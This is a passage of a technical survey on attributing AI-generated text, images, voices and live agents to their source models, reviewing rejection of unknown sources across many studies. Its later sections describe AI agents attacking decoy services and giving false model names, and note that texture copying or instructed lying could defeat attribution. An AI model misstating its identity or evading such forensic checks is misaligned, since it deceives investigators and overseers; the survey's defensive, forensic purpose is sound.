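A trained classifier can have an explicit rejection threshold, but text benchmarks seldom test one. OpenTuringBench, a 2025 benchmark by Lucio La Cava and Andrea Tagarelli, contains about 497,000 AI-written texts from seven models, averaging under 500 words. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares datasets and lists OpenTuringBench as testing new subject areas but not attribution of texts from unseen models. Its results are therefore little evidence of how often a classifier would correctly answer "none of these".

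Shetty and colleagues built a test that includes unseen models. They had ten models write 325 books, averaging 49,000 words, and cut the opening and closing pages, where a title or other marker might reveal the source. They held out one model at a time, trained each method on the other nine, and applied the same rejection threshold to books by known and unseen models.

Their own method, TRACE, runs GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a book and records how uncertain GPT-2's prediction is at each token. It then plots each token's uncertainty against the next one's. The resulting map shows, for example, how often an unpredictable word follows a predictable one. TRACE attributes a new book to the model with the most similar reference map, unless the similarity falls below the threshold.

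The scores below come from the version of the experiment with 10 to 35 training books per model. They are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a method's answers that are right) and recall (the share of cases it finds), and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Known models | Known models, new genres | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram (short sequences) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| BERT-AA (neural network) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
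| DeTective (neural network) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, best version for unseen models | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TRACE, best version for known models | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Every method handled known models well but unseen ones badly. The low F1 scores for unseen models mean that the methods often attributed books by unseen models to known ones, although an F1 score is not the share of books a method rejected. The version of TRACE that recognised known models better was worse at rejecting unseen ones.

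With only three to five training books per model, an older method called GLTR scored 0.44 on unseen models, ahead of DeTective's 0.40, but it scored 0.00 on known models.

TRACE was much better at rejecting human authors than unseen AI models. On books by ten human authors from Project Gutenberg, both versions of TRACE in the table scored a perfect 1.00, while DeTective scored 0.16. Testing TRACE only on human writing would therefore overstate how well it rejects unknown sources in general.

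The experiment is small, and some results varied greatly with the random choice of training books. The n-gram method's result of 0.28, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.35. The ten models also came from only seven developers. When GPT-5.1 was held out, GPT-4.1 stayed in the library, and several classifiers tended to assign an unseen model's book to another model from the same developer. The results could be quite different for a developer with no models in the library.

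### Testing one text against one model

The error rates of the methods so far were measured, and may not hold for the next text. A statistical test that checks a single text against a known model M can have a mathematically proven limit on its error rate, provided its assumptions are true.

The investigator runs the text through M and notes, at each position i, the probability pᵢ that M gave to every possible next token. The surprise of the token that actually appears, tᵢ, is −ln pᵢ(tᵢ), which is large for unlikely tokens. The surprise to expect at that position, if M is choosing, is the entropy

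Hᵢ = −Σ pᵢ(v) ln pᵢ(v), with the sum running over all tokens v.

The test statistic is the average difference between the two over the n tokens of the text:

D = (1/n) Σ [−ln pᵢ(tᵢ) − Hᵢ].

If M wrote the text, some tokens will be more surprising than expected and others less, and D should be close to zero. How close follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. If M never picks a token with a surprise above B, then

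P(|D| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/B²).

Suppose B is 10, which means that M never picks a token with a probability below about 1 in 22,000, and the investigator rejects M whenever D is at least 0.5 away from zero. A text of about 740 tokens, or some 550 English words, is enough to keep the chance of wrongly rejecting M below 5%. At 1,500 tokens the limit is about 0.1%. At 200 tokens it is 74%, which is no help to anyone. (The true error rate may be much lower, since the inequality allows for the worst case.)

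As with the rank test, the same limit holds for wrongly answering "none of these" after testing every model in a library.

Text from an unknown source can also have a D near zero. Suppose M always gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, so the expected surprise is 1.04. An unknown model uses only the first two tokens, each half the time. The average surprise of its text under M is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, which is also 1.04. Collecting more text would not help, because D would stay near zero even though the unknown model never uses the third token. Guaranteeing that unknown models are caught would again require assuming a minimum distance between them and M, here in average surprise.

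The limit on false rejections has conditions too, and an anonymous text is likely to break several of them:

- The investigator needs M's probabilities for every token. Anyone can compute these for a model with public weights, but a company may not reveal them for its own. Using a similar open model as a stand-in voids the guarantee.
- The probabilities must reflect the prompt. If a user asked for an essay in the style of a Victorian sermon, its vocabulary will look surprising to a test that leaves the request out.
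- The settings must match. A service that makes a model's choices less random produces text with less surprise than the entropy predicts.
- Nobody may have edited the text. If an editor replaces 6% of the tokens with ones whose surprise is 9 higher than expected, D rises by 0.54 and the test rejects the true source.

In the last three cases, a longer text does not help and may make things worse, because it reduces the random variation in D and so D settles more firmly on the wrong value.

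### Testing a collection of outputs

An investigator may have thousands of outputs from the same source, such as the files in a code repository. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) presents Anubis, a verification tool for this situation. It tests whether most of a set of code samples came from one particular model.

Anubis first draws an equally large set of fresh samples from the suspected model. It then sorts both sets into buckets by the probability that this model gives each sample, so that probabilities in the same bucket are within a factor of two of one another.

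Next, for each bucket, Anubis computes the share of each set's samples that fall in that bucket or an earlier one. It rejects the suspected model if the largest gap between the two sets' shares exceeds a threshold. If 30% of the fresh samples but 55% of the disputed ones fall within the first 20 buckets, the gap there is 25 percentage points, which would be hard to explain by chance in large sets.

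A different model could still match this spread by favouring different programs with similar probabilities. Anubis therefore also uses a variant of the chi-squared test inside each bucket to check whether the same samples occur about equally often in both sets. It accepts the suspected model only if both comparisons succeed. This is more thorough than comparing average surprise, because the unknown model in the three-token example would fail one of the two comparisons.

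Canonne and colleagues prove that an idealised version can distinguish a source very close to the suspected model from one far away with at least 80% probability. But the number of samples it needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs, and the square root of that is about 3 × 10²³. The theorem also assumes that the model spreads its probability almost evenly over all possible outputs, which no useful language model does.

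Only experiments support the practical version, but their results are good within their scope. With about 2,000 samples, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.9 when distinguishing between models such as DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGemma and Stable-Code. It also works on mixed sets if the two possibilities are far enough apart, for example when either at least 85% or at most 15% of the samples come from the suspected model. But these experiments compared the suspected model with a few known alternatives, so the results may not hold for an unknown one. Programmers also usually test, format and trim generated code before anyone else sees it, which, as Canonne and colleagues acknowledge, violates the assumptions of the idealised test.

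### Length, topic, language and editing

The texts in Desai and colleagues' experiment were fairly long, with medians of 874 words for news articles, 1,008 for op-eds and 2,008 for stories. Argon named the right laboratory for 94.7% of texts of 500 to 999 words by the three big companies' models, and for about 99% of longer ones. Opus 5.5 stayed near 98% at every length. Only 29 of these texts had fewer than 500 words, so the results are almost no evidence of how accurate attribution would be for a paragraph or a social media post. Shetty and colleagues describe adapting TRACE to texts of fewer than 10,000 tokens as an open problem, so it isn't yet suited to most essays.

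A change of topic hurts attribution less than a missing source does. In Shetty and colleagues' experiment, DeTective's score fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on books in new genres and to 0.49 on books by unseen models. Topic matters more when the library is small. With three to five books per model, DeTective's score fell from 0.53 to 0.27 on new genres, because that was too little text to separate each model's style from its subject matter.

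Strong judges do almost as well in other languages as in English. Desai and colleagues collected 1,190 op-eds in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish. Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98.2% of those from the three big companies, compared with 99.1% of their English op-eds. For the other eight laboratories, it was right for 15.8%, compared with 18.1% in English. Its accuracy for those eight was lowest in Hindi, at 7.6%.

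Trained classifiers can also handle many languages if they have examples of each. La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, trained classifiers on news articles in 18 languages written by humans and seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The best two had an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.125 for guessing. Their adapted version of the OpenTuringBench detector scored 0.90 overall, with 0.96 in Slovak and 0.78 in English. But the classifiers transferred poorly to dissimilar language families or scripts. An investigator with a disputed Arabic text therefore needs reference outputs in Arabic. A classifier trained only on English could wrongly rule out a known model because the text is in another language.

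There is less evidence on human editing, because Desai and colleagues' experiment on naming the laboratory used unedited texts. Their other experiments, in which Argon rewrote human authors' texts in a less recognisable style while keeping the content, give some idea of what editing might do. On private peer reviews, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon at naming the author fell from about 41% to about 15%. Accuracy fell much less on stories and research papers, partly because what a person writes about can reveal who they are. Subject matter is a weaker clue to which model wrote a text, so a thorough rewrite might reduce accuracy more when the task is to identify a model.

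Even light editing can remove some of the cues. The habits the judges cited included curly quotation marks and a missing Oxford comma for GPT, and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks for Gemini. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed one story to Gemini 3 Flash largely because of mixed apostrophes with stray spaces after them. A word processor can change such details automatically when someone pastes the text in, so the investigator should ask for the earliest available copy and test that.

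## Attributing an image or a synthetic voice

An image usually gives an investigator more to measure than a short text. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image has about three million colour values, and the software that produced them leaves small regularities in them that viewers cannot see.

Most current image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels. The decoder repeats the same calculations across the whole picture as it fills in fine detail, and this leaves a faint texture, mostly in the high frequencies (rapid changes from one pixel to the next). Models that share a decoder tend to leave similar textures, even if different companies made them. For example, HiDream reuses the decoder of the Flux models, and Livne and colleagues found that HiDream images group with Flux images.

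The noise pattern that identifies a camera comes from slight differences in sensitivity between the sensor's pixels, so it stays in the same place in every photograph and is specific to one device. An image generator leaves a texture that repeats across the picture. Every copy of the model leaves the same texture, so it can indicate which model made the image but not who ran it.

### Reading the texture

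Livne and colleagues built a method called Raw-Patch Attribution to read this texture. It cuts a picture into squares 64 pixels wide, and a small neural network scores each square for every known generator. The method then averages each generator's scores over all the squares and attributes the picture to the generator with the highest average. Suppose there are two generators and three squares, with scores of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The averages are 2 and 1.67, so the method picks the first generator even though the second scored higher on one square.

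The network was trained on 750 images per generator. On DRAGON, a collection of images that 25 generators made from the same captions, it identified the generator 91.9% of the time from a single square, 98.2% from sixteen squares and 98.9% from every square. On OpenFake, which has 27 generators and more varied prompts, sizes and settings, accuracy was 95.0%. In both collections, about 85% of the errors were confusions between generators from the same family or between neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion.

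Two experiments support the fine-texture explanation. In the first, accuracy on DRAGON fell to 46.1% when the researchers removed the lower half of the frequency range, which carries most of the visible content, and to 13.8% when they removed the upper half. In the second, they added the high frequencies from one generator's picture to a real photograph, a flat grey field or another generator's picture. The stronger the added texture, the more often the network attributed the image to the generator the texture came from. Scrambling the texture in blocks of eight pixels weakened the effect but did not remove it.

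The transplants also suggest that someone could cause a picture to be misattributed to a generator by copying that generator's texture onto it. Livne and colleagues did not test their method against deliberate deception. They also could not tell how much of the texture comes from a model's weights and how much from settings such as the number of generation steps.

### Generators the network had never seen

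To test rejection, the researchers randomly chose 17 of the 27 OpenFake generators as known, trained a network on those and held out the other ten. They repeated this with five random draws. Accuracy on the known generators averaged 95.8%. They used the leading candidate's softmax share as the familiarity score, which separated known from unknown generators with an average AUROC of 0.896.

They then set the threshold to accept 95% of images from known generators. The table gives the results for ten of the held-out generators.

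| Held-out generator | Images rejected | Draws in which it was held out |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% | 1 |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% | 2 |
| Midjourney 7 | 69% | 2 |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% | 3 |
| SDXL | 41% | 3 |
| SDXL Juggernaut | 18% | 2 |
| Grok 2 | 13% | 3 |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% | 2 |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% | 1 |

Twenty-five generators served as the unknown source at least once, and their rejection rates averaged about 53%. The rates in the table vary widely, and the method rejected fewer than half the images from 11 of the 25 generators. It accepted 97% of the images from DALL·E 3, compared with 95% of those from the generators it had trained on.

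Some of the failures occurred because the unknown source was related to a known generator. SDXL and its four fine-tunes in the collection had an average rejection rate of 26%, because when one of them was the unknown source, the known generators usually included some of the others. Midjourney 6 was the unknown source in only one draw, in which Midjourney 7 was among the known generators. If the network attributed Midjourney 6 images to Midjourney 7, it still identified the correct developer.

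But neither DALL·E 3 nor Grok 2 had another member of its family in the collection, and the network still assigned their images to known generators with high confidence. The researchers do not explain why. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a new generator with no known relatives will be easy to reject. The individual rates are also uncertain, since each comes from at most four draws and may depend on which other generators were known.

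The network also has no category for real photographs. In the transplant experiment, it attributed even an untouched photograph and the flat grey field to a generator. The threshold might reject some photographs, but Livne and colleagues do not report how many. As with text, the investigator should first establish that an AI made the picture.

### Training with stand-ins for unknown generators

Researchers have tried to prepare classifiers for generators that do not yet exist. An early method, POSE (Yang et al., 2023), trains on artificially altered images. Its known classes are 14 generators and one class for real images, which in testing also included photographs from two unfamiliar collections. POSE correctly classified 94.8% of images from known classes.

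The networks that alter the images have only two layers. Larger networks changed them too much, which made the artificial unknowns too easy to recognise and less useful for training. POSE's AUROC was 0.92 on 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion, compared with 0.83 for the benchmark's unknown generators. Stable Diffusion was a new kind of generator at the time, quite unlike those in the benchmark, so this result is only weak evidence of how well POSE detects unknown generators that resemble known ones.

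*Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* uses unlabelled images instead. Its classifier decides only whether an image came from OpenAI's DALL·E 3. It is first trained on 200 DALL·E 3 images and 67 from each of three other generators. Training then continues on 938 unlabelled images, which stand in for images collected from the web. The method treats all of these as "not DALL·E 3". Some of them did come from DALL·E 3, so the method limits how much worse the classifier may become on the labelled images.

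This raised the average AUROC for distinguishing DALL·E 3 from Midjourney, Firefly and SDXL from 0.904 to 0.927. However, the unlabelled images included some from all three of the other generators, so the figure does not show how the classifier would handle a generator absent from training. The classifier also has no rejection step, so there is no rejection rate to report. The paper cites OpenAI's report that its own DALL·E 3 classifier flagged about 5% to 10% of images from other AI models as DALL·E's.

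In *One for All*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a verification method without any AI-generated images. They altered real photographs with a simulator that can imitate the traces of more than 1.6 trillion possible generator designs. A second network learned to tell these traces apart, whatever the picture showed. The trained system can test whether a picture came from a particular model, even one absent from its training.

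Its AUROC was 0.94 on one collection of recent generators and 0.83 on another, where an earlier method had done no better than guessing. On POSE's benchmark, its OSCR score, which combines attribution and rejection, was 88.5%, about nine points above the best earlier method. These results are promising for attributing output to a model released after the investigator built the library, but the investigator must already suspect that model and have some of its output for comparison.

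### New members of known families

*DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that attributes a picture first to a family of models and then to a specific model. The method runs the candidate models on the disputed picture, so it needs their weights. It covers 24 models in six families, all with public weights, but could not cover DALL·E 3 or Midjourney, whose weights are private.

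To test for a family, DNA compresses the picture, restores it with that family's decoder and measures how much it has changed (ℓ₁). It then repeats the process on the restored picture and measures the change again (ℓ₂). The test uses the ratio

r = ℓ₁ / ℓ₂.

A picture from the family has already been through this decoder, so both rounds change it by similar amounts and r is close to 1. Any other picture changes more in the first round than in the second, because the first round moves it towards what the decoder can reproduce. If the two changes are 0.008 and 0.002, r is 0.008 / 0.002 = 4. DNA adjusts r for how smooth the picture is and compares it with a threshold for each family. It returns "none of these" unless the picture meets the threshold for exactly one family.

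If one does, DNA adds random noise to the compressed picture and has every model in the family predict that noise. The model that made the picture should predict it best. DNA then corrects for each model's usual level of error and names the model with the lowest score. It cannot answer "none of these" at this stage.

For images from the 24 known models, DNA identified the right family 92.3% of the time on average and the right model 89.1% of the time. The test material also included three unknown generators and three collections of real photographs. The separate test for each family was good at telling that family's images from others, but the paper does not report how often the whole procedure labelled images from the unknown sources "none of these".

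It does report results for an unknown model from a known family. The researchers left out one model at a time and added an experimental rejection threshold within the family. At a threshold that accepted 95% of images from known models, the method rejected only 20.3% of images from the left-out model, and the AUROC was 0.651.

Raw-Patch Attribution rejected a similarly low share of images from SDXL and its fine-tunes, although it works very differently. If a new model is related to a known one, both methods would attribute roughly three quarters or more of its images to the wrong model. That wrong model may still belong to the right family, so the finding should name the family and leave the exact version open.

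### Grouping the rejected images

A rejected image is not attributed to any generator, but it may share a source with other rejected images. In Face-trace, a method for synthetic faces, Infantino and colleagues group the rejected images by similarity, without specifying the number of generators in advance.

The software found ten groups for the ten unknown generators, but only because two mistakes cancelled out. It split DALL·E 1 into two groups and merged Nvidia's Sana with Tencent's Hunyuan. Of the grouped images, 87.7% came from the main generator in their group, a measure called purity. But the software sorts only rejected images, and the threshold had already let through 52% of the images from unknown generators.

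In another version, images arrive over time, and a group counts as a new source only once it contains at least 300 sufficiently similar images. The researchers started this version with groups for seven unknown generators, and it discovered the remaining three. In a test with two generators from other collections, it created two new groups, but their purity was only 78.9% because images from one generator ended up in the other's group.

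A social network with thousands of suspicious pictures could use such groups to link cases and notice that a new generator is in use. An investigator with only one picture could compare it with existing groups but could not form a new group.

Grouping might also help with images that a threshold wrongly accepts. In one of their five draws, Livne and colleagues grouped the images from all ten held-out generators, including those the threshold had accepted. DALL·E 3's images formed a clear, separate group, even though the threshold had accepted nearly all of them. The network had detected something distinctive about these images that its confidence score did not reflect. But the experiment did not include images from known generators, so it does not show whether DALL·E 3's images would also have been grouped separately from those.

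Once investigators have labelled images from a new generator, they can quickly add that generator to the library. Livne and colleagues added all ten missing generators by retraining only the last layer of the network, which took about two minutes. The network then identified 85.1% of images from the new generators, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. With only ten labelled images from each of nine generators in a different collection, accuracy was about 72%.

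### What compression and resizing do

Online platforms often shrink pictures and save them as JPEG files, which discard fine detail. This is a serious problem for methods that depend on that detail, and Giusti and colleagues warn that compression or smoothing easily destroys high-frequency traces.

Livne and colleagues trained a second version of their network on compressed, blurred and resized images as well as clean ones. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.0%, less than a percentage point below the original's, and it was much more accurate on altered ones. It had learned to use coarser texture. When the upper half of the frequency range was removed from the images, it still identified 83.3% of them, compared with 13.8% for the original.

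These figures are for closed-set attribution. The researchers did not measure how compression or resizing affects rejection, so the rejection rates for Imagen 4, DALL·E 3 and the others may not hold for pictures from social media. They also applied only one change at a time in training, but a platform may both shrink and compress a picture.

Yang and colleagues included unknown generators in their tests of compression, blur and resizing, but reported only the combined OSCR score, which does not show how much of a loss came from worse rejection of unknown generators. These changes lowered the score considerably unless POSE had trained on similar ones. With that training, mild compression or blur lowered it by no more than about 10%.

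Infantino and colleagues measured rejection separately, using images with one to three random changes, including compression, cropping, resizing and blur. Face-trace rejected about half the images from unknown generators, much as it had without the changes, and accepted most images from known ones. However, the changes made known generators' images look less familiar on average, which increases the risk of false rejections. The changes reduced grouping accuracy far more. In a test on all the unknown generators' images, the purity of the groups fell from 89% to 47% after one change and to 29% after three.

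Compression affected DNA the most. When Wang and colleagues saved images from the Stable Diffusion 2 family as JPEGs at a quality of 75 out of 100, the share that DNA assigned to the right family fell from 97.8% to 9.6%. They do not say how many of the failures were rejections and how many were assignments to the wrong family. Rejections seem more likely, because compression moves a picture away from what the decoder can reproduce and so raises the ratio. If so, a result of "none of these" might mean only that someone had saved the picture as a JPEG.

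A modified family test, based on frequencies instead of individual pixels, raised the share to 44.2%. When the researchers uploaded 100 images to Facebook and downloaded them again, the modified test identified the right model for 31% of them, compared with 3% for the original test. Neither experiment included unknown sources, so the effect of compression on DNA's ability to reject them remains unmeasured.

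As with text, the earliest available copy is the best one to test. If only a compressed copy exists, the investigator should compress and resize the reference images the same way before setting the threshold.

### Synthetic voices

Speech synthesis also ends with a step that can leave a trace. Many systems first predict how strong each frequency should be at each moment, and a component called a vocoder turns this prediction into a sound wave. Other systems produce a sequence of codes that a decoder turns into sound. Researchers call the task of identifying the system behind a synthetic recording "source tracing".

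One way to train a network for this task is the proxy-anchor loss, which comes from image retrieval. The network converts each recording into a list of numbers and learns a reference list, or proxy, for every known speech system. Training pulls recordings towards their own system's proxy and pushes them away from the others, with the most weight on recordings that are furthest from where they should be. A natural familiarity score is then

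F(x) = max s(x, m), over all known systems m,

where s(x, m) is the cosine similarity between recording x and the proxy for system m, which ranges from −1 to 1.

A new system that uses the same vocoder as a known one could easily be close to the known system's proxy, so it is reasonable to expect the pattern found with images, where methods identify known sources well but reject new ones unevenly. This is only an expectation, and the rejection rates for images are not estimates for voices.

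Recordings also vary in ways that have nothing to do with the speech system. If all the reference recordings from one system use the same voice, a network may learn to recognise the voice rather than the system. A useful test of rejection would therefore use the same voices for known and unknown systems.

The test should also include the kind of channel that carried the disputed recording. Messaging apps compress voice notes, and a traditional telephone call transmits only frequencies up to about 3,400 hertz, so any trace above that is lost. If the reference recordings are studio-quality files and the disputed one is a phone call, a poor match may be due to the phone line rather than an unknown speech system.

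## Identifying a live model or agent from its behaviour

An investigator with access to a running system can ask it and every candidate the same questions under matching conditions, which is rarely possible with a found text. The investigator can also repeat a question. One reply of "42" to a request for a random number is weak evidence, but the investigator can estimate from thirty replies how often the system picks 42, and this rate differs a great deal between models.

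Much of this work builds on LLMmap, a tool that turns a system's answers to eight questions into a signature and finds the closest stored match. It reached more than 95% accuracy across 42 model versions. But its questions are fixed and some resemble attacks, so a service with safety filters may refuse them. A long system prompt can also change the answers. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) instead starts with an ordinary question from the service's own field. It compares how the service and each candidate model answer the question, how each continues the service's reply, and how each handles a follow-up. Across 18 system prompts, this method picked the right model from 27 candidates 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points above the baseline.

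### One-word answers

A fingerprint can require much less than that. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten simple requests, such as naming a random number, colour or city, in four languages. Most models received each request 30 times. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57.

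To compare two sets of answers, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)], where M = ½ (P + Q) and H(P) = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v).

P and Q give the share of each answer v for the two models, and M is their average. The entropy H measures how spread out the answers are. The result is 0 if the two models' shares match for every answer and 1 if the models have no answer in common.

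Suppose one model answers 42 half the time and 37 half the time, and another always answers 42. The first has an entropy of 1 and the second 0. Their average is 75% for 42 and 25% for 37, which has an entropy of about 0.81. The divergence is therefore 0.81 − ½ (1 + 0), or 0.31. In Bruckner's data, the median divergence for one request in one language was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

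Bruckner used these distances for verification, accepting a claim that a service runs model X if the service's answers are close enough to X's on average. When the threshold was set so that false claims were accepted at the same rate as true claims were rejected, that rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of request and language and 10.6% with eight.

This test doesn't require any outputs from the impostor, so it can rule out X even if the real source isn't in the library. But to conclude that the source is none of the models in the library, an investigator has to rule out every one of them, and the chance of at least one false acceptance grows with each test.

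The company running a model can also affect its answers. For 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, the median distance averaged over all requests was 0.227, compared with 0.140 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 for different models. Ten of the pairs were far enough apart to overlap with the range for different models. The provider may have compressed the weights to save money or be running an older version, so a catalogued model from an unfamiliar provider can look unknown. Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, so the error rates may not apply to them.

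### Why a fuller library makes rejection harder

CAPTA, a test that websites can give visiting AI agents in place of a CAPTCHA, uses multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as which colour of the rainbow to pick. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models each question about 50 times and recorded how often each model chose each option. To identify an agent, CAPTA uses these records to estimate how likely each candidate model is to give each of the agent's answers, multiplies each candidate's probabilities together and picks the candidate with the highest product.

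Suppose a question has five options and a candidate chose "red" in 36 of 40 reference answers. CAPTA adds one to every count so that no option has a probability of zero. "Red" gets 37/45, or 82%, and an option the candidate never chose gets 1/45, or 2%. If an agent repeatedly chooses options that a candidate rarely chooses, the product of the probabilities for that candidate soon becomes very low.

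CAPTA was right 99.0% of the time with ten questions and every model in the library. For the open-set test, the researchers used 30 questions, divided the 25 models at random into known and unknown groups, and removed the unknown ones from the library. They set the rejection threshold using held-out reference answers from the known models, aiming for a false rejection rate of 1%, 5% or 10%.

| Known models | Unknown models | Unknown rejected, 1% target | Unknown rejected, 5% target | Unknown rejected, 10% target | Known identified, 1% target | Known identified, 5% target | Known identified, 10% target |
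|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 95.5% | 97.9% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| 10 | 15 | 91.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 89.5% |
| 15 | 10 | 83.3% | 92.5% | 96.0% | 98.8% | 95.0% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 5 | 79.7% | 89.9% | 94.5% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 89.8% |

These results are much better than those for single texts or images. With 20 known models, making the threshold stricter by moving the target from 1% to 10% raised the rejection of unknown models from 79.7% to 94.5%, but cut correct identification of known models from 98.6% to 89.8%.

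At the 5% target, the share of unknown models' answers that CAPTA wrongly attributed to a known model rose from 2.1% with five known models to 10.1% with 20. Yan and colleagues do not explain the increase, but it may follow from how the method works. CAPTA accepts an output if its best match in the library is good enough, and adding a model to the library can only improve the best match for an unknown model's output. Known models' outputs already match their own entries well, so the threshold stays about the same and more unknown outputs pass.

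A larger library is also more likely to contain a close relative of the unknown model. For example, Grok-4.5 and Grok-4.6 were among the hardest models to tell apart. If Grok-4.6 is unknown, the chance that Grok-4.5 is in the library is 21% (5 in 24) with five known models and 83% (20 in 24) with 20. The test can't separate these two effects. The number of unknown models also changed along with the number of known ones.

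Adding models to the library is still worthwhile, because CAPTA can then identify them. But a rejection rate measured with five models does not apply to a library of 20, so the investigator has to measure it again after adding models. How much to trust an accepted match also depends on how often the true source is outside the library.

The known and unknown models in this test answered under the same conditions, whereas real agents work on different tasks with different instructions. When MiniMax-M3 chose a museum exhibit, it most often picked dinosaurs, but during a flight-booking task it picked something related to space nine times out of ten. In another experiment, the agent software OpenClaw added a warning that outside content was untrusted. With ten answers, CAPTA identified Claude Sonnet 5 only 67.1% of the time in OpenClaw, compared with 100% in other agent software, Hermes Agent.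 With thirty answers, the OpenClaw figure rose to 96.5%. A threshold set without such instructions might therefore reject known models more often than intended.

### Watching an agent browse

A website can also try to identify an agent without asking it anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and the time between them. The researchers used these records to calculate 41 features, such as the average pause before a click, and trained a classifier on them. The pauses were the most useful clues.

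When the library included every model, the classifier's average F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks. The researchers then left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier's scores separated its sessions from those of the other 13. Most AUROCs were above 0.60, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. The best, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions, was 0.84.

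ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the library, with an F1 score of 0.96 on the same Wikipedia questions. When the researchers left it out, its AUROC was 0.47 on those questions and 0.38 and 0.46 on the two shopping sets. An AUROC of 0.38 means that a session by Seed looked more familiar than a session by a known model 62% of the time, so a threshold would tend to reject known models before Seed.

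Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that a model can be easy to tell apart from a fixed set of models without being recognisable as new. If the training data contains none of Seed's sessions, training does not teach the classifier to use the features that set Seed apart, and it may confidently assign Seed to another model.

A known model can also become unrecognisable when its task changes. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.97 for Qwen3.5-27B on one set of Wikipedia questions, but only 0.02 when the researchers trained the classifier on the other set. Changing the harness reduced the classifier's overall performance almost to chance, although training on sessions from both harnesses restored most of it. An agent whose behaviour matches nothing in the library may therefore be a known model with an unfamiliar harness or task.

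Identification is less accurate for short visits. The average F1 score was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.56 after 50. It reached 0.72, close to the score for complete sessions, after about 100 events.

### Agents that attack a decoy

An agent that breaks into a computer system may leave behind text it wrote as well as a record of its actions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that release fake credentials only after the agent submits some writing. One service requires a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on LLMmap, ran simulated attacks on these services with 15 models.

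The paper's behavioural method counts short sequences of characters in the agent's writing and names the known model whose average is nearest. The paper calls this "open-set" in the same sense as LLMmap, but the method has no rejection threshold, so it would attribute an attack by an unknown model to one of the 15 known ones.

Even for the 15 known models, the behavioural method alone was right only 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on another. The paper's main result, an accuracy of 90% or more, comes from a combined method that uses the name the agent has given for its model and analyses the writing only if there is no usable name.

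A separate decoy identifies the harness. For instance, it may leave a request unanswered and record how long the agent waits. The researchers compiled its rules from the source code of about 20 harnesses but tested the method on four, so an unusual waiting time can point to a harness they did not test. For the four they tested, the method was right in 92% of runs.

### What models call themselves

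The decoys also require agents to state which model they are running. Agents gave at least one name in 95% of the simulated attacks, and gave the correct name at some point in 89%. But they often gave several names, and at least one was false in 32% of attacks. Only 49% of all the names given were correct, while 25% were placeholders, 18% were models no longer in service, and 7% identified only a company.

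Different models gave the same false names. Thirteen of the 15 called themselves an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once, and 12 called themselves GPT-4o. In one attack, Grok-4.6 connected to the decoy 123 times using 69 different identifiers, and gave its true name only once. An investigator who saw only one of the other connections would have been misled.

The first model name an agent gave was correct in 76% of attacks. Pasquini and colleagues raised this to 89% by skipping placeholders and a list of common false names, then taking the first name that remained. This rule fails when the real source is on the list, so it would discard the correct name if someone were still running one of the listed older models.

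Models do much worse when someone asks them which model they are. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers (8%) gave the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash said it was GPT-4o mini all ten times. The attacking agents may have done better because they could find the model's name in their harness's settings. Many of the names they gave were in the format the OpenRouter platform uses to route requests, such as "openrouter/moonshotai/kimi-k3". If so, the name is evidence of the agent's settings, which its operator controls.

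A stated name can still be a useful lead, particularly for a model missing from the library. In a small public trial, one decoy recorded an attacker that named DeepSeek V4.1 as its model. DeepSeek V4.1 was not among the 15 models, so the behavioural method could not have produced that answer. The investigator would still need other evidence to confirm the name, since an operator can conceal a model by telling it to give a false name or by changing how it behaves.

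### Checking resold access

Many people use commercial models through resellers, which may secretly substitute a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested three of these resellers, each claiming to offer the same eight models. Using LLMmap, they found that 11 of the 24 services (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised.

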